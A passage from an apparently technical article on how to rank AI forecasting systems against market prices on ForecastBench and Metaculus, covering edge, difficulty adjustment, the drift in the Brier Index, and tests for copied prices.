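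In the July 2024 round, the market price had a Brier score of 0.069, better than all 130 configurations, so every configuration had a negative edge. A GPT-4o configuration with the market price in its prompt ranked first, with a Brier score of 0.100 and an edge of −0.030. Of the top 15 configurations, 14 had the price in their prompts. Switching to edge to stop rewarding copied prices would not have changed the ranking. A program that submitted the price unchanged would have come first on both measures.

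Vaticinus Research concludes that benchmarks should never publish edge as a ranking. Dominus recommends that ForecastBench draw a line on its leaderboard at the score a forecaster would get by copying market prices. The two recommendations are compatible because the line shows where edge is zero, which readers need to know, without changing the order of the entries.

The zero point matters more now that some systems score close to the market price or better than it. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a system of that name, gives results on another set of ForecastBench market questions. The market price scored 0.096, the best earlier language-model system scored 0.109, and the new system scored 0.075. Both systems had access to the price. The earlier system's edge was −0.013 and the new system's was +0.021, so only the new one beat the price. A raw score of 0.08 would have been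 worse than the price on the July 2024 questions but better than it on these.

### Systems that answer different questions

Suppose A answers only questions 1 and 3, and B answers only questions 2 and 4. A has a Brier score of 0.052 and B has 0.125, so A wins on Brier score. But the price's Brier score was 0.050 on A's questions and 0.360 on B's. A's edge is therefore −0.002 and B's is +0.235, so B wins on edge. The proof no longer applies because the crowd's score is no longer the same constant for both systems.

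Edge gives the better answer here, since B also beat A when both answered all four questions, but it can still mislead. If B had answered only questions 1 and 3, and C only 2 and 4, C would have won on both Brier score (0.025 against 0.100) and edge (+0.335 against −0.050), even though B was better over the full set. The prices on questions 2 and 4 were both on the wrong side of 0.5, which left a lot of room to beat them, and subtracting the price's score does not correct for that.

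Forecasters on ForecastBench have answered unequal question sets. Its superforecasters answered questions only in July 2024, and 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026, while AI entrants have answered up to 3,076 questions from 33 rounds. According to Dominus, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.083 on their questions, and the market scored 0.100 on the same ones. The market's average over the whole pool was 0.077. A system that copied the market price on every question in the pool would therefore have had a better Brier score than the superforecasters, but an edge of zero compared with their +0.017.

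Individual superforecasters also chose different questions from one another. Vaticinus Research compared the 23 who had answered at least 20 of the 56 market questions in its data. The correlation between their Brier ranking and their edge ranking was only 0.358. These are five of them, with the price's score worked out by adding the other two scores:

| Superforecaster | Questions answered | Brier score (rank) | Price's Brier score on the same questions | Edge (rank) | Rank after two-way adjustment |
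|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F01 | 20 | 0.013 (1) | 0.075 | +0.062 (4) | 1 |
| F04 | 20 | 0.050 (4) | 0.053 | +0.003 (20) | 10 |
| F15 | 30 | 0.100 (15) | 0.171 | +0.071 (1) | 6 |
| F17 | 29 | 0.102 (17) | 0.167 | +0.065 (2) | 4 |
| F23 | 23 | 0.198 (23) | 0.109 | −0.089 (23) | 23 |

F04 has a much better Brier score than F15, but the market forecast most of F04's questions well. F15 answered questions that the market forecast badly, and beat the market by a wide margin. Each answered only 20 or 30 questions, so luck could explain much of these differences.

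### Why a two-way difficulty adjustment removes the price

The last column of the table uses a two-way difficulty adjustment, which estimates a skill for each forecaster and an ease for each question at the same time:

score of forecaster f on question i = overall average + skill of f + ease of i + error

With this adjustment, Brier scores (with the sign reversed, so that higher is better) and edges give the same skill estimates, because the model compares forecasters on the same question and the crowd's score cancels out of each comparison.

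To see this in the example, let C answer all four questions while A answers 1 and 3 and B answers 2 and 4. On question 1, A's squared error is 0.0144 and C's is 0.16, so A is ahead by 0.1456. Their edges on that question are −0.0044 and −0.15, and A is again ahead by 0.1456. Using edges adds the price's squared error of 0.01 to both scores, and the model treats the question as easier by exactly that amount. The estimated skills stay the same. (With so few questions they are also unreliable. The adjustment would rank A first and B last, the reverse of the order when all three answer everything.)

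Among the 23 superforecasters, the adjusted scores from the two starting points agreed to about 15 decimal places. Vaticinus Research concludes from this that the price contributes nothing to a fair ranking, whether or not the question sets match. But that conclusion depends on using a two-way model, which estimates a question's difficulty from how the other forecasters did on it. If an evaluator measures difficulty by the price's error instead, the adjusted score is the edge. The two methods can rank forecasters differently. For example, F15 is first by edge and sixth after the two-way adjustment.

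ForecastBench uses both methods. Dominus found in the benchmark's code that, for market questions on the tournament leaderboard, the adjusted score is the forecaster's Brier score minus the market's, which is edge with the sign reversed. The baseline leaderboard applies a two-way adjustment to market questions. The market price can therefore affect the order on the tournament leaderboard when entrants answered different rounds, but subtracting the market's score would have no effect on the baseline leaderboard.

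### Other choices that change the order

Even when every system answers every question, several common ways of scoring against a crowd do more than subtract a constant. Applied to the four-question example, they give different winners or ties:

| Method | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean edge | −0.0011 | +0.0925 | +0.0625 | B, C, A |
| Mean edge, counting questions 2 and 4 twice | −0.0007 | +0.1400 | +0.1533 | C, B, A |
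| Average of per-question skill scores | −0.11 | −0.62 | −4.03 | A, B, C |
| Mean absolute error (lower is better) | 0.405 | 0.325 | 0.325 | B and C tie, then A |
| Questions on which the system beat the price | 0 | 2 | 2 | B and C tie, then A |
| Profit from betting $1 on each disagreement | −$1 | +$1 | +$1 | B and C tie, then A |

**Question weights.** An evaluator might count questions 2 and 4 twice because their prices were closest to 0.5. C did better than B on those two, so C moves into first place. A Brier score with the same weights gives exactly the same ranking. A benchmark can also weight questions unequally without choosing a weight for each one. ForecastBench's overall score gives market questions as a group the same weight as questions generated from datasets. The superforecasters have 57 resolved market questions and 521 resolved dataset questions, so each market question counts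 about nine times as much.

**Averaged ratios.** The usual Brier skill score divides a forecaster's average squared error by the price's and subtracts the result from 1. On shared questions the divisor is the same for everyone, so the order stays the same. Computing a skill score for each question and then averaging can change the order. On question 1, the price was 0.9 and the event happened, so the price's squared error was only 0.01. C's error of 0.16 is 16 times as large, which gives it a skill score of −15 on that question and outweighs its good results elsewhere. A ranks first because it stayed close to the price, but a system that copied every price would have scored zero and beaten it. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, objects that the usual form's perfect score is often unattainable, because some uncertainty is outside the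 forecaster's control.

**Rescaling each question before averaging.** The Brier Index takes a square root, but this doesn't change the ranking because ForecastBench takes it after averaging. Kučinskas and colleagues point out that applying the same formula to each question first would in effect rank systems by mean absolute error, which would generally change the ranking. B and C would then tie because their absolute errors have the same total, whereas squaring penalises C more for missing question 3 by 0.6.

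**Counting wins** means crediting a system with beating the price on a question if its forecast was higher than the price and the event happened, or lower and it did not. The number of wins is therefore a kind of hit rate, with the price as the threshold instead of 0.5, and it ignores how far the forecast was from the price. It also rewards dishonesty. Suppose the price is 0.10 and a forecaster believes the chance is 0.30. An honest forecast wins only if the event happens, so the forecaster expects it to win 30% of the time, compared with 70% for a forecast of 0.05. Counting wins by round instead of by question also discards information. In Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's simulation, two agents with edges of +0.0041 and +0.0034 both beat the market in 52% of rounds.

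Betting profit depends on the price of each contract and the size of each stake, so ranking systems by profit can give a different order than ranking them by edge. In the example, B and C earn the same profit because they disagree with the price in the same direction on every question and the rule always stakes $1.

### Why honest forecasts still score best

Subtracting the crowd's score keeps the Brier score proper when the crowd's price is fixed, because the forecaster controls only p in the expected edge, (b − q)² − (p − q)². Weighting the questions also keeps it proper, as long as the evaluator sets the weights before the outcomes are known and independently of the forecasts. Averaging ratios makes the score improper because each question's weight then depends on its outcome.

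The reference also must not depend on what the forecaster reports, but it does if it is an average that includes the forecaster. Suppose a panel has four members, the other three average 0.60, and the fourth believes the chance is 0.80. If the fourth reports 0.80, the panel's average is 0.65 and the forecaster's expected edge is 0.0225. Reporting 0.76 lowers the average to 0.64 and raises the expected edge to 0.0240, because the panel's expected score worsens by more than the forecaster's. Leaving each forecaster out of its own reference removes this incentive to misreport.

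Two scores can rank systems identically and still create different incentives. Kučinskas and colleagues first described the Brier Index as strictly proper because it always improves when the Brier score does, then corrected this in March 2026 after readers objected. A proper score stays proper if you add a constant or multiply by a positive one, but it may not if you take a square root, as the Brier Index does. The distortion is severe for a single question, where the best report is 0 or 1 unless the forecaster believes exactly 0.5. It fades quickly with more questions. In their example of ten independent questions, each with a 70% chance, the best report was very close to 70%.

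Propriety also covers only what forecasters report on a question, not which questions they choose to answer. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, show that under a mean relative score, a forecaster should skip any question where the expected edge is below their current average. In their example, the crowd is at 5% and a forecaster knows for certain that the event will not happen. Forecasting 0% would earn an edge of only 0.0025, so someone with an average edge of 0.05 would lower it by answering. Ranking by total edge instead of mean edge removes this reason to skip, though it rewards entrants for answering more questions.

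## Comparing systems that answered different questions

An evaluation that runs for years adds new AI systems as they come out, and each one forecasts events that are still uncertain when it enters. A model that entered in July 2024 and one that entered in May 2026 may have no questions in common. Their raw Brier scores then differ partly because of skill and partly because one model got easier questions.

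### How much depends on the draw

*Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2% of the variation in seven models' Brier scores to the question and 0.5% to the model. Kevin Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, attributes 62% to question difficulty in a comparison on ForecastBench questions. These shares describe scores on single questions. Averaging over many questions reduces the effect of which questions a system happened to get, but slowly. In Dominus's ForecastBench data, the market's squared error has a variance of about 0.022. If a system answers 57 independent market questions, as the superforecasters did, the average difficulty of its set has a standard error of √(0.022/57), or about 0.02. That is larger than the superforecasters' edge over the market, which was 0.017. With 3,076 questions, the standard error falls to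 about 0.003.

People on open forecasting platforms also choose what to answer, and *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) points out that they could lower their Brier scores just by picking easy questions. Its remedy is to standardise each score within its question:

standardised score = (forecaster's Brier score − question's mean) ÷ question's standard deviation

As a side effect, the division makes tiny differences on a question where everyone answers between 0.02 and 0.04 count for as much as large differences on a question where answers vary widely. This favours systems that are slightly bolder than others about near-certainties. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts without dividing, using the median of the previous 11 forecasts from different people as the reference. This also accounts for timing, because those people had nearly the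 same information as the forecaster being scored.

ForecastBench directly limits how much a model can choose its questions. A model must answer 95% of them to appear on the leaderboard, and the benchmark enters a forecast of 0.5 for any it skips. Skipping 5% of the market questions would worsen the score of a system that normally gets 0.08 by about 0.0085, which is half the superforecasters' edge, so the rule favours systems that rarely crash or time out.

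### Comparing systems only where they overlap

The simplest remedy is to compare two systems on the questions that both answered. Murphy tested a forecasting system called BLF on two ForecastBench rounds, from October and November 2025, against entrants, some of which had answered only one round. The baseline in the last column repeats the market price on market questions and gives a historical base rate on the rest, without using a language model.

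| System | Rounds answered | Brier Index | Baseline's Brier Index on the same rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLF | Both | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | October | 70.5 | 69.0 |
| Foresight-32B | November | 69.3 | 70.8 |

BLF leads Grok by 1.4 points on the October questions, which is well within noise (p = 0.51). Its overall lead appears larger, at 2.8 points, because BLF earned much of its total on the easier November round. BLF's lead over Foresight grows from 4.0 points to 5.6 when both are scored on the same questions.

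Pairing does not favour either system, but it needs questions that both systems answered, and Grok and Foresight have none. They can only be compared through something that answered both rounds, such as the baseline. Grok was about 1.5 points above the baseline in October and Foresight was 1.5 below it in November, so the gap between them is about 3 points relative to the baseline, compared with 1.2 in raw scores. Neither system's difference from the baseline is statistically significant. All the methods below make this kind of indirect comparison, but they use different links.

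### ForecastBench's two-way model

ForecastBench ranked entrants by raw Brier score until October 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute switched to a difficulty-adjusted score. Half of the benchmark's questions have no market. These dataset questions are generated from time series and ask, for example, whether an inflation rate will be higher on a certain date. The benchmark estimates their difficulty with the two-way model introduced above, in which a_f is forecaster f's typical squared error and dᵢ is how much harder question i is than average. The model is fitted by finding the values that bring the sums a_f + dᵢ closest to the actual squared errors. One way to find them is to start with every dᵢ at zero and each a_f at the forecaster's average error. Each dᵢ is then set to the average amount by which forecasters' errors on that question exceed their a_f, and each a_f is recomputed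 as the forecaster's average error after subtracting the question difficulties. These two steps are repeated until the values stop changing. The final a_f is the difficulty-adjusted Brier score, up to a constant.

Suppose a human panel answered only the first of two rounds, a newer model only the second, and an older model both. These are their average Brier scores:

| | Human panel | Older model | Newer model |
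|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.10 | 0.14 | |
| Round 2 | | 0.19 | 0.16 |

On raw scores, the humans lead the newer model by 0.06. But the older model did 0.05 worse in round 2 than in round 1, which under the two-way model means the round 2 questions were harder. The older model trailed the humans by 0.04 in round 1 and the newer model by 0.03 in round 2, so the estimated human lead over the newer model is only 0.01.

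This estimate may be wrong because the older model's training data was further out of date by round 2. If that accounts for 0.02 of its decline, the questions were only 0.03 harder and the humans' real lead is 0.03. The two-way model therefore favours recent entrants whenever the AI models that link the rounds get worse with age. According to Dominus, ForecastBench reduces this problem by dropping models from the difficulty estimation once they are more than a year past their training cutoff.

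Each link in a long chain also adds error. GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters, and the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged in 2025 that their relative performance was "fully extrapolated through intermediate models". Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* makes the same objection to comparisons between AI systems and superforecasters in general. Responding to the claim that AI had reached parity, Good Judgment later objected that the extrapolation gets less reliable every month. That criticism is fair for the dataset half, where the chain keeps getting longer. New human forecasts on current questions would fix this, and the institute has announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

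### Using the market's own error as the difficulty

For market questions on the tournament leaderboard, dᵢ is the market price's squared error, so the adjusted score is edge with the sign reversed. The adjustment needs no chain of models, because every market question has a price. Yang and colleagues recommend a market baseline for a similar reason, as a rough measure of how predictable an event was when the forecast was made.

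Dominus explains that the institute relies on the price alone because forecasters should rank above the market only by outperforming it. A two-way model can break that rule. Suppose the market scores 0.05 and most entrants score 0.20 on one group of questions, while both score 0.10 on a second group of the same size. A system that answers only the first group and scores 0.06 is 0.14 better than most entrants, while the market is only 0.075 better on average over the two groups. The system would rank above the market despite losing to it on the questions it answered. If difficulty is instead measured by the market's error, the system's edge is −0.01 and it ranks below the market.

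The institute also tested its method by simulation. In a simulation the forecasters' true skill is known, so the researchers could check how well each score recovered the true order. A rank correlation of 1 means the order is exactly right and 0 means it is unrelated. Dominus reports these results from the institute's methodology paper:

| Score | Rank correlation with true skill |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
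| Peer score | 0.81 |
| "Absolute" Brier skill score | 0.78 |
| Raw Brier score | 0.64 |

The result is good evidence against ranking by raw scores when question sets differ. It is weaker evidence for the adjusted score over the peer score, because the order of the top methods depends on how the simulated forecasters behave and which questions each one answers. The simulations did include scenarios where the market and the forecasters disagreed more than usual about which questions were hard.

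Subtracting the market's error assumes that a question that adds 0.10 to the market's error also adds 0.10 to everyone else's. In Dominus's data, such a question added only 0.067 to the average forecaster's error, so the remaining 0.033 counts as edge without reflecting skill. One reason is that when an unlikely event happens, a cautious forecaster has a smaller error than a confident market. The adjustment therefore favours cautious systems that happened to get many questions with surprising outcomes.

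The questions the superforecasters answered may have favored them, because the market did worse on those questions than on the whole pool. Dominus checked for this by reweighting the questions to match the pool's mix of prices, using the difficulty pattern of the stronger entrants. The superforecasters' edge rose slightly, from 0.0173 to 0.0179, so the mix of prices had not helped them.

Changes in the market's accuracy are harder to correct for. If traders forecast better in 2026 than in 2024, a system entering in 2026 needs more skill to get the same edge, so the method favours earlier entrants. The two-way model tends to favour later entrants as its linking models age.

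### Equal weight for market and dataset questions

Without equal weighting, ForecastBench's overall score would mostly measure performance on time series, since far more dataset questions have resolved.

Equal weighting still gives a lot of credit for skills that have little to do with judging news. In Murphy's comparison, Grok was 1.9 points below the baseline on market questions and 4.7 above it on dataset questions, so it came out 1.4 points ahead overall. A system that can download a price history and calculate how often the series rises over 30 days gains on half of the total score, even if its forecasts on market questions don't improve on the market price. Good Judgment argues that AI has a structural advantage on dataset questions because they come with plenty of historical data and clear base rates. The market column by itself is a better measure of edge over the crowd than the overall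 score.

### The Brier Index and its moving constant

An adjusted market score is a small number around zero, such as −0.0173, with no obvious meaning for most readers. ForecastBench turns it into a Brier Index in two steps. First it adds back a constant C, the market's average Brier score over all resolved market questions, so that the result looks like an ordinary Brier score:

rescaled score = C − edge

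Then it applies the index formula given earlier, 100 × (1 − √score), to the result.

On 11 August 2026, C was 0.0769. The superforecasters' edge was 0.0173, so their rescaled score was 0.0596. Its square root is 0.244, which gives an index of 75.6. Kučinskas and colleagues explain the scale with an imaginary forecaster who always gives the same probability to the true outcome. To score 75.6, that forecaster would give 75.6% to every event that happens and 24.4% to every event that doesn't. The index does not mean that 75.6% of the forecasts were right.

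In April the superforecasters' index had been 80.3. Their forecasts and their edge were the same in both months. Only C had changed:

| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' edge | +0.017 | +0.017 |
| Superforecasters' rescaled score | 0.039 | 0.060 |
| Superforecasters' Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Index of a system that copied the price on the scoring date | 76.3 | 72.3 |

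As questions resolved over the summer, the pool gained more questions that the market had forecast badly, and C rose by 37%. The superforecasters lost 4.7 points because of questions they had never seen.

C is the same for every entry on a given day, so the drift cannot change that day's order in the market column, but it makes comparisons across dates misleading. The best AI entrant had a market index of 75.8 in April, according to Good Judgment, and was 4.5 points behind the superforecasters that month. Comparing its April score with the superforecasters' 75.6 in August would make it seem to have matched them already.

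Gaps can also change when forecasts don't. The superforecasters' lead over a price copier shrank from 4.0 points to 3.3 this way. Ratios are even less stable. Good Judgment converted the April figures back to Brier scores of 0.039 and 0.059 and concluded that the AI's error was about 50% larger. If both edges had stayed the same until August, the scores would have been 0.060 and 0.079, and the AI's error would have been 33% larger. Only the difference of 0.02 between the scores does not depend on C.

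The square root also affects trends. A given improvement in Brier score adds more index points when the score is already good, so a trend that is linear on one scale is curved on the other. When Kučinskas and colleagues switched scales in early 2026 using the same data, their projected date for AI to match superforecasters moved from March to May 2027.

A designer can avoid the drift by fixing C on a certain date, or by publishing the edge itself, which Dominus recommends. A report that uses the index should give the date and the price copier's index on that date.

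### Metaculus's relative scores

Metaculus adjusts for difficulty by comparing forecasters with one another. On a yes-or-no question, if p is the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, the peer score at any moment is

peer score = 100 × (ln p − average of ln p over the other forecasters)

On a hard question everyone's log score is low, and subtracting the participants' average removes this shared effect. The resulting scores on a question add up to zero, and a score of zero means average accuracy among the participants. The site averages the score over the whole life of the question, so it favours systems that forecast early and keep updating.

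A peer score of zero is therefore an easier standard than matching the crowd. In its report on a 2025 tournament for forecasting bots, Metaculus says its community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, has an average peer score of 12.9. A median usually does better than most of the individual forecasters because their errors partly cancel. A forecaster with a peer score of 5 is better than the average participant but may still be much worse than the crowd's combined forecast.

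A spot peer score applies the same formula to the forecasts standing at a single moment. According to Metaculus's *Scores FAQ*, that moment is normally when the site reveals the community prediction. In the bot tournament, where most questions stayed open for only two hours, it was when the question closed. A score of zero means average accuracy at that moment. Spot scores suit systems that forecast once, because those systems aren't penalized for not updating.

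A head-to-head score is a spot peer score with only two participants:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(first forecaster's p ÷ second forecaster's p)

A score of zero means the two forecasters were equally accurate. A score of −20 means the first forecaster typically gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the second did.

Peer scores depend on who else entered. Suppose an event happens after A gave it 0.8, B gave it 0.6 and C gave it 0.4. Then replace C with a stronger forecaster, D, who gave it 0.9:

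| Forecaster | Probability | Peer score with C | Peer score with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | +49.0 | +8.5 |
| B | 0.6 | +5.9 | −34.7 |
| C | 0.4 | −54.9 | |
| D | 0.9 | | +26.2 |

B made the same forecast both times, but its peer score fell from above average to far below it. A's head-to-head score against B is +28.8 in both cases. Peer scores favour systems that face weak competitors, and on a platform where entrants choose their questions, the strength of those competitors varies from question to question.

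Metaculus has run a simple bot based on GPT-4o since its first bot tournament. The bot came 4th of 55 in the third quarter of 2024, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96 in later tournaments. Metaculus reads this as weak evidence that the other bots improved, but cautions that ranks are sensitive to how many competitors join late, that OpenAI updated GPT-4o along the way, and that the bot's news source and prompt also changed. A similar bot based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet placed more erratically in the same tournaments: 13th, 42nd, 34th and 54th.

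The tournaments rank bots by the sum of their spot peer scores. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots in 22nd and 24th place had average scores good enough for the top five, but had answered far fewer questions. Ranking by the sum keeps a bot from winning on a few lucky forecasts. It also favours systems that take part from the first day, and a strong model released halfway through cannot catch up on the questions it missed.

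Metaculus's FutureEval project has a separate leaderboard for comparing models released at different times. It combines head-to-head scores between models into one skill score per model, chosen so that the difference between any two models' skill scores is close to their average head-to-head score. GPT-4o is set to 0, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses. A model that beats GPT-4o by 10 points gets about 10, and one that beats that model by 5 gets about 15, even if it was never compared directly with GPT-4o.

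The Metaculus leaderboard uses a method close to the two-way model, with log scores in place of squared errors, and it has the same problem with ageing models. Metaculus counts only forecasts made within a year of a model's first one, because accuracy tends to fall as training data goes out of date. Comparing models while they were fairly new is useful for tracking progress, but it can overstate how well an old model would forecast today. The ranking also penalizes overconfident systems more than ForecastBench's does, because it uses log scores.

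### Item response theory

All of these methods treat a given lead over the other forecasters as equally informative whichever question it came from. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, drops that assumption. An exam question that strong students usually get right and weak ones usually get wrong says a lot about a student. One that both groups get right equally often says nothing, however hard it is. In a common version of the theory, the chance that a person with skill θ answers question i correctly is

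chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−aᵢ(θ − dᵢ)))

where dᵢ is the question's difficulty and aᵢ is its discrimination, meaning how sharply success depends on skill. Take two questions with difficulty 0. If the discrimination is 2, someone with skill 1 succeeds 88% of the time and someone with skill −1 succeeds 12% of the time. If it is 0.2, they succeed 55% and 45% of the time. When the computer estimates a person's skill, a success on the first question counts ten times as much as one on the second.

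*An IRT forecasting model* extends this to probability forecasts by linking it to proper scoring rules. The model estimates each forecaster's expertise together with the difficulty and discrimination of each event, all on one scale. A simple version multiplies the forecaster's skill in the two-way model by a discrimination for each question:

score of forecaster f on question i = ease of i + aᵢ × skill of f + noise

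If every aᵢ is 1, this is the ordinary two-way model. Otherwise, it gives more weight to questions that separate strong forecasters from weak ones. That can make a ranking more precise when many questions are so nearly settled that everyone gives almost the same answer.

Item response theory estimates how informative each question is from the entrants' own results. If most of the leading systems follow the market price, questions on which the price did well will seem to separate strong systems from weak ones, and will get the most weight. A system that is good at spotting the market's mistakes would then do its best work on questions with little weight. The method therefore favours systems that resemble the current leaders, which is a serious drawback when the aim is to find an edge over the crowd.

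Forecasts also differ from exam answers because luck affects which answer is right. Suppose good forecasters give an event 90%, weak ones give it 50%, and it doesn't happen. The good forecasters have a squared error of 0.81 and the weak ones 0.25, so judging by this one outcome, the question seems to favor weak forecasters. A model that allows only positive discrimination would give the question a weight close to zero, which would reduce the penalty for forecasters who were confident and wrong. The weights then depend on the outcomes, which removes the guarantee that honest forecasts score best. The evaluator could avoid this by estimating discrimination for each type of question from earlier rounds and publishing the weights before anyone forecasts.

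## Separating copied prices from added information

Difficulty adjustment makes scores comparable, but it can't show whether a forecast came from independent research or from the market price. To find out, an evaluator can start by calculating the score a system would get by copying the price, then run each system with and without the price. Evaluators need a different measure to tell whether a system's forecasts add information that the price does not already reflect.

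### The score a pure copier would get

ForecastBench shows entrants an older market price than the one it scores them against, so a program could copy either price. In an August 2026 reanalysis of 423,396 resolved market forecasts, Dominus calculated how each approach would have scored on the Brier Index. Copying the price on the day the forecast was due would have scored 72.26, and repeating the older price from the prompt would have scored 70.93. About three-quarters of the leaderboard entries (204 of 273) did no better than repeating the price they were given. The superforecasters' median forecast scored 75.6, and the best-known AI entry, from the company Cassi AI, scored 76.6.

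The copier's score has to be recalculated for every set of questions. On the 200 market questions that Murphy used, repeating the crowd's price scored 81.5 on the unadjusted index, which corresponds to a Brier score of 0.034. A system scoring 80 on those questions would have lost to the copier, even though 80 is well above Dominus's 70.93. None of the four agents that had both the price and search tools beat the copier by a statistically significant margin. Murphy's agent came closest, 2.3 points ahead. A simpler version that did not keep a running summary of its evidence scored between 78.9 and 80.4 with three language models, so it would have done better by submitting the price unchanged. With 200 outcomes, and only 100 for two of the agents, the comparison could easily miss a real improvement of a few points.

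An entry can also score above or below the copier by luck. Dominus therefore took the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions and redrew each one's questions at random 2,000 times to see how much its edge varied. 442 entries did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, two did significantly better: a Cassi entry from May 2026, with an edge of +0.022, and the superforecasters' median, with +0.017. Chance alone would produce about two such results among the 90 entries that were not clearly worse than the market.

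These two are still more credible than a pair picked out of 527 for their high scores, because other people had singled them out before Dominus ran the tests. For example, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) describes Cassi's system as the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

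Dominus is slightly too harsh in describing the 442 as losing to the price they were shown. The test uses the newer price, so an entry that copied the price in its prompt exactly would have an average edge of −0.0076, and with enough questions it could be one of the 442. Probably somewhat fewer than 442 entries lost to the price in their own prompt.

### Running systems with and without the price

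ForecastBench runs its own baseline models twice on the same questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. Dominus compared 2,916 matched pairs of forecasts from 30 runs. Showing the price raised the index by a median of 15.66 points, and 29 of the 30 runs improved. Without the price, the typical run scored 51.5, barely above the 50 a constant forecast of 0.5 would get. With the price, the typical run scored 68.1, still below the copier's 70.93, so on average the models' changes to the price made it worse.

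Search tools can change this. Bridgewater AIA Labs, part of an investment firm, tested its forecasting system on 76 of ForecastBench's market questions in all four combinations of search and price. The market price alone had a Brier score of 0.096, and *AIA Forecaster* gives these scores for the system:

| | Price hidden | Price shown |
|---|---|---|
| Without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| With search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

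Without search, the system scored worse than the market price even when shown that price, as did ForecastBench's baseline models. With search, it beat the price without seeing it. Bridgewater's researchers argue that showing the price hides the value of search, because the price alone closes about 42% of the gap between the versions with and without search. Their table gives this argument little support, since search improved the score almost as much with the price shown (0.028) as with it hidden (0.031). With 76 questions, the differences are also uncertain.

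A system that can search the web can find the market price even if the prompt omits it. To prevent this, Bridgewater's researchers blocked the websites of the largest prediction markets. Tao and colleagues removed search results that showed the question's own market price, an approach that also covers news stories quoting the odds.

Tao and colleagues also let one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, see the prices and trade on them. Its disagreement with the market shrank by about half, and its Brier score improved by 0.018, from 0.028 behind the market's to 0.010 behind. Most of that gain required no insight into when the market was wrong. Moving every forecast halfway to the price always cuts such a gap by at least half, so that alone would have left the model no more than 0.014 behind.

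A paired experiment like this is the best available evidence of how much a system depends on the price, but it covers only systems that someone runs both with and without the price. Companies that enter ForecastBench submit one set of forecasts and do not publish their prompts. Good Judgment rightly complains that nobody has explored whether the leading systems forecast independently or merely aggregate market prices. An organiser could ask entrants for a second set of forecasts made without the price, but this would be hard to enforce because the organiser cannot see what a company's system looks up.

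### Why closeness to the price does not prove copying

Without a paired experiment, evaluators often look at how closely forecasts follow the market price. Besides the correlation of 0.994 mentioned earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that GPT-4.5 gave the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions and that its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. The institute had included those prices in the prompt, so copying is the natural explanation. Dominus found similarly close forecasts among outside entries whose prompts are unknown. In one anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard, 67% of forecasts were within half a point of the price.

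For such entries, closeness is much weaker evidence. A high correlation is easy to get when questions range from nearly impossible to nearly certain. If prices have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points across questions, and a forecaster who has never seen them differs from them by a random error of about 4 points, the correlation will be 0.994. Counting near-matches has a similar problem because many ForecastBench questions are nearly settled. A forecaster who gives 1% to every remote possibility will be within half a point of any price between 0.5% and 1.5%. The count also depends on the threshold, and Dominus warns that widening the threshold raises the count steeply.

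A forecaster who sees the price and ends up near it can also be forecasting well. A price reflects the views of many people, so a sensible forecaster moves towards it unless there is a reason not to. The superforecasters had the market price for all 90 of their market questions. One of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." That forecast is identical to one copied from the market, although the forecaster had considered the question and agreed with the price.

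The ten-day gap between ForecastBench's two prices can help show where a system's forecast came from. If the price moved from 30% to 50% in those ten days and a system forecast 30%, it probably relied on the older price in its prompt. If it forecast 50%, it may have looked up the current price, or it may have read the same news as the traders. Many such questions would show which price a system tends to follow, but not whether a system that matches the live price copied it or worked it out from the news.

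Records of what a system did are more direct evidence. According to Good Judgment, the *Financial Times* tested an AI forecaster on US interest-rate decisions, and the system wrote in its reasoning for one of them that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A language model's written reasoning does not always accurately describe how it reached its answer, so a log of the pages it opened is better evidence. Even a log shows only that the system consulted the price, and someone who already has the price needs to know whether the forecast improves on it.

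### Measuring added information

Added information is how much better outcomes can be predicted from the price and the forecast together than from the price alone. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* defines it with two logistic regressions, which are formulas for turning inputs into a probability. They work with log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). One regression uses only the price:

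log-odds of yes = a + b × (log-odds of the price)

The other also uses the forecast:

log-odds of yes = a + b × (log-odds of the price) + c × (log-odds of the forecast)

A computer chooses a, b and c separately for each regression, so that it gives the actual outcomes the highest possible probability. The log-likelihood, LL, is the sum of the regression's log scores over all N questions. Then

added information = (1/N) × [LL(price and forecast) − LL(price alone)]

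The units are nats per forecast. A gain of 0.01 nats means the probability given to the actual outcome rises by about 1% on average (geometric mean).

This number is too high when there are few questions. An extra input always improves the fit a little, even if it consists of random numbers. When the forecast contains nothing new, twice the total gain in log-likelihood follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom in large samples, and the mean of that distribution is 1. The average gain per question is therefore 1/(2N), and subtracting it gives

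corrected added information = added information − 1/(2N)

The correction is 0.002 nats for 250 questions and 0.01 for 50.

Consider 100 questions that the market prices at 0.6, of which 60 happen. A forecaster splits them into two groups:

| Forecast | Questions | Happened | Probability fitted from the price alone | Probability fitted from price and forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 35 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
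| 0.35 | 50 | 25 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

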